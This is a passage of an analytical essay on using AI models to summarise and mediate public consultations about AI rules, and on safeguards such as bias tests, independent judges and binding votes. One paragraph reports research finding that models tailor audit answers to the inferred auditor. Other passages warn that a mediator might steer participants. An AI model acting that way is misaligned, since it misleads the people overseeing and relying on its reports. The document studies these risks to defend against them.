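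This reply is convincing when a person eventually reads or hears what the participants said. It is weaker when a model conducts the interviews, sorts the answers and chooses the quotations, because the organisers may then see most of what people said only as percentages. Telling those participants that somebody listened to them would be misleading, even if the percentages were correct.

Rules for AI may affect a model that mediates the deliberation more directly than they affect the participants, because developers train models on rule documents. In a deliberation about tax, the model has no share in the consequences, since it doesn't live under tax law as a citizen does. When the rules are about AI, it has something closer to a stake in the outcome, which is a reason for more caution about letting it speak for participants. The model still isn't an equal partner, because participants can't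 hold it to account for what it reports.

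## Safeguards against circularity

Organisers who choose an AI mediator can still guard against circularity at several points. Testing the mediator for bias and limiting its discretion would improve a deliberation on any subject. Other safeguards each address mainly one problem: judging circularity, conflict of interest or training circularity. For example, a developer that hires outside checkers may still train its next model on the summary they checked.

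### Detecting a tilt

The mirrored-comments test distinguishes a mediator's tilt towards one stance from a tendency to exaggerate whichever stance is in the majority. Suppose 60% of comments support a rule that chatbots must refuse medical questions. A tester writes a second set with every comment's stance reversed, so that 40% support the rule, and has the mediator summarise both sets.

Say the summaries report 70% support for the original set and 42% for the mirrored one. If a tilt t adds the same amount to both results, and an exaggeration m moves each result towards that set's majority, then

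0.60 + t + m = 0.70

0.40 + t − m = 0.42

Adding the two equations gives the tilt, and subtracting them gives the exaggeration:

t = (0.70 + 0.42 − 1) / 2 = 0.06

m = (0.70 − 0.42 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.04

The mediator adds six points to support for the rule regardless of public opinion, and four points to whichever side is larger. The tester would have found a ten-point error from the first summary alone, but could not have told how much of it came from each bias.

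Many summaries give no percentages, so the tester might have to show them to people who haven't read the comments and ask them to estimate how many participants support the rule. A model's output also varies from run to run, so each set needs perhaps 20 summaries. Running the model costs little, and most of the work is writing the mirrored comments and reading the results, which people do themselves.

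Nobody seems to have run this test on a public deliberation, but Rickman ran a similar one on social care records from an English local authority. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* used Llama 3 to swap the gender of the person in each record, then had models summarise both versions. The test covered 617 records, according to *Sex and gender in digital mental health*. Google's Gemma described men's cognitive decline and fracture risk objectively, but described the same facts about women in softer terms, as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Llama 3 showed no such gap. The method can therefore reveal a bias that nobody would notice from a single summary, and help an organiser choose between models.

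Reversing an opinion is harder than swapping pronouns. "An AI tutor rescued my daughter's maths grade" has no exact opposite, and if the mirrored comments are vaguer or angrier than the originals, the tester may mistake the effect of that difference for bias in the system being tested. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. The browsers' summaries toned down some partisan stances more than others, but a close reading of 20 articles and their 60 summaries traced at least part of the difference to the articles themselves. A model that writes the mirrored comments could also bias them, so people should write them or at least check them.

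A test set with comments from only two sides cannot show how well a model represents people in the middle. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) describes a test in which models summarised equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles. Most consistently, the summaries under-represented the centre. A test set should therefore include comments such as "It depends on the illness", and the tester should track them separately.

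The six-point tilt in the example might also arise because the mediator overstates agreement with any proposed rule. To check, the tester can restate the rule as "Chatbots may answer medical questions" and repeat the test. A mediator biased towards refusals would now understate support for the rule, while one that overstates agreement would again overstate support.

A mediator might also lean differently depending on whether its instructions name a ministry keen on AI or a consumer group as the client. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) warns that an audit score mixes a model's usual leaning with its accommodation to whoever seems to be asking, and recommends varying the asker's identity. The tester should start with the exact instructions that the deliberation will use, then change only the client's name.

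Using an AI judge to score a test of mediators would save a lot of reading, but it would bring back judging circularity. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses such a judge to rate, from 0 to 2, how unevenly a model treats paired political topics.

Outsiders can run such tests themselves if the organiser publishes enough. Attard-Frost's criticisms of Canada's consultation provide a useful checklist of what to publish: prompts, data flows, classification criteria, thresholds, and the procedures for human review and validation. If the organiser publishes the AI's instructions too early, a lobby group could write comments designed to exploit them. The organiser could leave a copy with a third party beforehand and publish it when comments close. Raw comments may also identify the people who wrote them, so someone has to check them before release.

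Publication lets other people repeat the work, but it does not make the instructions fair. Enríquez and colleagues point out that a manipulative system could be fully transparent about how it works. BetaKit could do its recount because Canada later published the survey responses. Michael Geist noted on his blog (2026) that the government had posted the experts' reports but not the responses, so at first readers could check only part of the summary.

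People can check some AI summaries without software. The Canadian government used AI tools to summarise its expert submissions, and one reporter read all 348 pages of them for BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*. A newsroom could hardly read 64,600 survey responses, but it could read a random sample.

An independent reanalysis may produce a different answer even when nobody has made a mistake. Gelauff advises organisers to analyse a Polis conversation again after it closes, and cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) that compared Polis's summary with summaries from two other methods. Participants felt better represented by a method from computational social choice, the study of voting rules and their algorithms. Organisers have a good deal of discretion if they can choose among several defensible methods after seeing the results, so they should choose the method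 beforehand.

### Limiting the mediator's discretion

When people vote on statements in participants' own words, a mediator can't later soften what they voted on. The 2023 data still shows that 179 people agreed with "AI should never control humans", whatever staff later did to the wording. This is among the best-tried safeguards, since Polis has worked this way for years. However, Polis limits each statement to 140 characters, which leaves little room for detail or reasons. The protection also ends when somebody rewrites the winning statement for training, unless people vote on the new wording too.

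For longer texts, organisers can require each part of a summary to link to the comments behind it. In Zaghouani's proposed system, software splits a draft into short clauses, finds the comments that each clause most resembles, and attaches a confidence score. Participants can look up what became of their comment. Each person can challenge at least three clauses per round, and members of small groups can challenge more. Every draft must include at least one minority criticism and a "tension" line for a conflict the group has not resolved.

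This blueprint still needs testing, and its reliance on resemblance is a weakness. "AI should rarely control humans" closely resembles "AI should never control humans", so the software might present the second sentence as good support for the first. A person comparing the two would notice the difference at once. The links are therefore most useful for saving human checkers time, and a high confidence score shouldn't replace reading the linked sentences.

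Frequency-aware prompting is meant to make a summary reflect how many people hold each view. Nannan Huang, Fayek and Zhang developed a version called REFER that has the model count how many texts take each side before it writes. They based it on research showing that people reason better about "20 out of 100 cases" than about an abstract probability. In *REFER* (2025), five models summarised sets of 30 political tweets or eight product reviews, some split evenly and others 75% to 25%.

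The counting instruction did little by itself, but it helped larger models when the prompt also told them to be fair or to think step by step. With the step-by-step version, one unfairness score for GPT-4o mini's review summaries fell from about 30 to 26. In one example the researchers examined, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote its summary without counting first. On a simpler measure, which counts each summary as either fair or unfair, about two-thirds of the tweet summaries were unfair with or without REFER.

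Summaries were fairest when the researchers put the true counts in the prompt. Ordinary users rarely know these counts, but the organisers of a deliberation often do, because participants have voted. Organisers should give the model the vote totals instead of asking it to count, since a model that misreads sarcastic comments will also miscount them. The experiments used older models and very short inputs, so it is unknown how much the totals would help with 1,000 comments.

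Accurate totals can still hide why people disagree. A minority report gives dissenters their own section, similar to the dissenting opinions that judges write in many courts. A mediator could write a weak version of their objection, so people who hold the view should approve the text or write it themselves. The organiser also needs a threshold for including a dissent, such as support from 5% of participants, because few people will read a report with 80 dissents. Any threshold will exclude some dissenters, but they can still point to their comments in the published data.

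Some newer systems make disagreement part of the main output. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for policymakers in which language models play people with a stake in a policy. One module chooses the roles. A second runs a debate in which every objection must quote the argument it attacks, and a proposal counts as agreed only if it survives the objections. A third reports the outcome under several value systems, including the UN's development goals. If the debate ends without agreement, the report explains the positions instead of picking a winner by majority vote.

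The roles in KITA AI are invented, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that its results do not count as consulting the population. They describe a way to test the tool against past policy debates but report no test results. *EJAI* (2026), a tool for disputes over data centres, likewise has two AI personas argue from the same evidence. It then sets out their exchange in a table and leaves the judgment to the public.

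Organizers of a real deliberation could use the report format to record what participants said. Such a report on the 2023 experiment would have included the dispute over the common good and individual liberty, which the constitution left out. KITA AI's debate rules would work less well for people. Under those rules, an argument loses if nobody answers an objection to it. That may be reasonable for software agents, but a person might fail to answer because they had to leave.

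A report full of disagreement also leaves the developer more freedom, because somebody still has to choose a rule. Such a report suits questions on which the public really is divided, provided the developer publicly explains its choice.

### Breaking judging circularity

A model's output can be evaluated by one or more models from other companies instead of by the model itself. This avoids the most obvious form of self-preference, but extra models add much less information than one would expect from their number.

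Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, 100 people had already given their answers. Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 2.6. Four judges, the number of models in Canada's pipeline, would be worth about 1.8.

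The panel's majority agreed with the human majority 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been related only through the difficulty of the items, the panel would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. If an organiser reports that nine models found a summary faithful, this is therefore much weaker evidence than it sounds. Human annotators' errors were also related, but less so. On the same measure, the annotators supplied the equivalent of four to six independent votes, depending on the dataset.

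*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that choosing judges from different model families does not reliably make their errors differ. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point added only about as much evidence as a tenth of an independent judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge. Disagreement among the human raters may explain part of this correlation, since a shared "error" on an ambiguous item may be a reasonable answer.

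None of these experiments tested summaries of political opinion, and models from different companies also have similar political leanings. It seems best to use several models to flag possible problems. If one of them reports that a summary has dropped the objections to AI tutors, a person can check. A person should still read a sample even if all the models approve.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore suggests that a dialogue among several models might have a further benefit by leaving a record of the positions taken and abandoned. A single model leaves one draft and one set of justifications, all traceable to the company that built it. Landemore adds that a few companies would still control all the models.

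Another option is a judge trained on human ratings, such as DeliberationJudge, the small model from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* Its average correlation with human ratings was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeliberationJudge takes 0.03 seconds per judgment, so it could compare a summary with 1,000 comments in half a minute. A typical language model would take more than two hours if it made the judgments one after another.

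The judge was trained on ratings from 4,500 people, a substantial expense for a single consultation but a modest one if many organisers share the tool. A correlation of 0.48 is still too low to certify one summary. The judge was somewhat better at ranking summarising models, with an average correlation of 0.70, but the ranking covered only five models, and the correlation for representativeness was 0.60. Because the judge learned from people's approval, it may also have learned to rate vague summaries highly if people tend to like them.

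A human group working in parallel gives the most independent check. In a cheaper version, a few people who haven't seen the model's summary write their own from the same comments. Any difference between the summaries then comes from the mediators, not the participants. The difference doesn't show which summary is wrong, so someone has to check both against the comments.

The more ambitious version randomly assigns participants to an AI or human mediator, so it can also test interviews and moderation. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes Stanford's online platform, which manages the queue of speakers and privately encourages quiet participants to speak. More than 30,000 people had used it by 2025. In a trial in Finland, opinions shifted by similar amounts under human and automated moderation, and these findings mostly held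 in a second trial in Nepal, despite greater technical difficulties. However, the platform only runs the discussions, and surveys measure opinion, so these trials did not test whether an AI can reliably summarize participants' views.

A random split also needs many people. With 500 participants in each half, a difference in support of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance, and the margin is wider when participants influence others in their discussion group. The mirrored-comments test would detect a six-point tilt in a summariser with far less effort.

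### Addressing conflicts of interest

A judge who owns shares in a company normally steps aside from its cases. An organiser can apply the same principle to AI mediation by keeping the model that will learn the rules, and every other model from the same developer, out of the summarising, drafting and checking. This has little downside when a good alternative exists, but the replacement could be more biased than the original model, so it makes sense to run the mirrored-comments test on both before choosing.

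Every AI company has a stake in some questions, such as whether developers should have to compensate people harmed by their models' medical advice. For these questions, organisers would need human drafters or a model from a university or public body. The developer's staff also have to stop choosing the questions and defining the categories, because an outside model helps little if they still do both.

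Outside conveners can take over that work. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists concentrated private control of deliberation infrastructure among the main risks of using AI in this field. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) sets out five models of public participation, including regional panels that contribute to scientific reports or summits, and an independent global assembly with members chosen by lot.

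In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements without Anthropic, so at least one developer has already accepted some outside control. But a convener that hopes for another contract has a reason to keep the developer happy. Paying the convener in advance and guaranteeing its right to publish would reduce this pressure. An outside convener may also know too little about training to write usable rules, which is a good reason to let the developer comment on drafts under its own name.

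In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of national governments as well as AI laboratories. They address how fast companies should develop powerful AI, and compare the problem to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each is tempted to chase a hare if they expect the others to leave. Companies and countries might slow down together if each could trust the others to do the same.

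Trust requires verification and a witness whom everyone believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access to their systems, but Landemore and Tang argue that these evaluators can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, if the labs hire them and set the thresholds they apply. The same reasoning applies to rules for chatbots. A developer's summary of public opinion may be accurate, but competitors and critics have little reason to trust it.

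A month earlier, Landemore had described a route to such an assembly in three stages:

1. AI companies use their models to consult people worldwide and produce an interim draft within months, broken down by region where opinions differ.
2. Participants discuss the issues with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of the draft.
3. Local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, send their results to a global assembly that can ratify, amend or supersede the earlier texts. The United Nations would be its natural convener.

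The first stage relies on the companies whose influence the assembly is supposed to check. Landemore accepts this because only they can reach hundreds of millions of people quickly. She concedes that the models are not neutral, citing an Economist investigation in which the values of 25 models were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in 88 countries. She also disclosed using Claude to brainstorm how the parts of the process would fit together.

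She answers that later stages can overrule the first, which is sound as long as those stages take place. If money or patience runs out after stage one, the companies' draft may become the accepted text by default. Even a full assembly would start with a draft that the models wrote, and its members can more easily amend the text than think of what is missing from it. They should therefore also receive the original comments.

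Nobody has run an assembly of this kind. National citizens' assemblies have shown that randomly chosen people can handle difficult subjects, but governments organised them and received their recommendations. An assembly independent of governments and companies would need another source of money, and the United Nations would not qualify because it is an organisation of governments. The assembly's decisions would also lack legal force. Landemore compares the resulting document to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though countries damage their reputations by ignoring it.

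### Breaking training circularity

The most direct way to stop results from shaping the next mediator is to use the same frozen model to summarise every consultation. The model's tilt also stays roughly constant on similar questions, so organisers can measure it with the mirrored-comments test and correct for it. Differences between consultations are then more likely to reflect changes in public opinion.

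Freezing the mediator would forgo the benefit of training on the results, which brought the mediator's reports closer to the public's own view in the toy model described earlier. An old model is also likely to understand new topics less well, and a company may withdraw it, so organisers would need a model whose weights they can keep. Freezing one model also doesn't stop newer chatbots from influencing what people think before they comment.

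Developers can keep AI-mediated text out of training data. An organiser could put a distinctive marker in every summary and draft, and the developer could filter out any document that contains it. The marker would disappear when a journalist paraphrased the summary, and other companies might ignore it. The developer would still need to learn what the public wants, and could train on the raw comments and votes, which mediation has not softened. Doing so seems better than ignoring the results, though some participants will have written their comments with a chatbot's help.

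Neither measure brings back an option that an earlier round lost. Organisers have to ask again to recover it, and could begin each consultation with statements that fell just below the previous cut-off and a random selection of the original comments. Suppose ten of 1,000 people had asked for a ban on AI control, and the final rule mentioned only oversight. A random selection of 100 comments would include at least one of the ten about 65% of the time, and a selection of 200 about 89% of the time. The drawback is that participants spend time on ideas that most people have already rejected. Nobody seems to have tried this in a consultation on AI rules.

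The last safeguard before training is a vote on the final text. *Beyond Moderation* describes Dynamic Deliberation, a system in which AI drafts consensus statements and participants vote on them during the process, so voting on AI-written text is practical. The vote is a safeguard only if people see the developer's exact wording and a real alternative.

The original participants can tell whether a draft reflects what they said, but the mediator may already have influenced them. A fresh sample of the public has had no contact with the mediator but hasn't heard the arguments either. Using both groups is better, and if they disagree, the organiser should find out whether the participants learned something or the mediator steered them. A public sample of 400 people would be large enough.

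### A minimum protocol for 1,000 people

In a consultation of this size, one person can read all 1,000 comments in about 33 hours, assuming each participant writes one comment that takes two minutes to read. This makes several of the more elaborate safeguards unnecessary, including panels of AI judges. For each problem, the following protocol keeps the safeguard that takes the least work.

| Step | Tried so far | Not yet tried |
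|---|---|---|
| 1. An outside convener sets the questions and chooses a mediator from a developer that the rules won't bind | An outside organisation moderated the statements in 2023 | Excluding the developer and its models from the whole process |
| 2. The convener runs the mirrored-comments test with the real instructions, and replaces the mediator or corrects the numbers if it finds a tilt | Gender-swapped care records | Reversed opinions in a public deliberation |
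| 3. Participants comment and vote on one another's exact words, starting with some options that the last round dropped | Voting on participants' own statements | Bringing back dropped options |
| 4. The model receives the vote totals and writes two complete drafts, with source comments for each rule and a list of unresolved disputes | True counts in prompts for short sets of tweets and reviews; reports of disagreement between AI personas | All of these together, with real participants |
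| 5. Two people who haven't seen the drafts read every comment and write their own summary | Human readings of Canada's expert submissions | A blind human summary alongside an AI one in a consultation on AI rules |
| 6. Participants and a fresh sample of 400 choose between the two drafts and the existing rules, in the wording that training will use | Votes on AI-written statements; ratings by a fresh sample | A binding vote on the training text |
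| 7. The convener publishes the comments, votes and instructions, and the developer explains every departure from the result and keeps the mediator's text, other than the adopted rules, out of training | Publication of comments and votes | A public explanation for each change, and the training exclusion |

Nobody seems to have run all seven steps together. The extra work is only about two weeks of reading in total, a few days of testing and a short survey of 400 people. Getting the developer to cooperate is harder, because step 6 requires it to accept a result it might not like.

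An organiser who can't afford the whole protocol should keep the human reading in step 5 and the vote in step 6. Both work without access to the model and can catch problems that no tester thought to look for. A developer that refuses a binding vote could still hold an advisory one and publish the result, so everyone can see where its final rules differ from what people chose.
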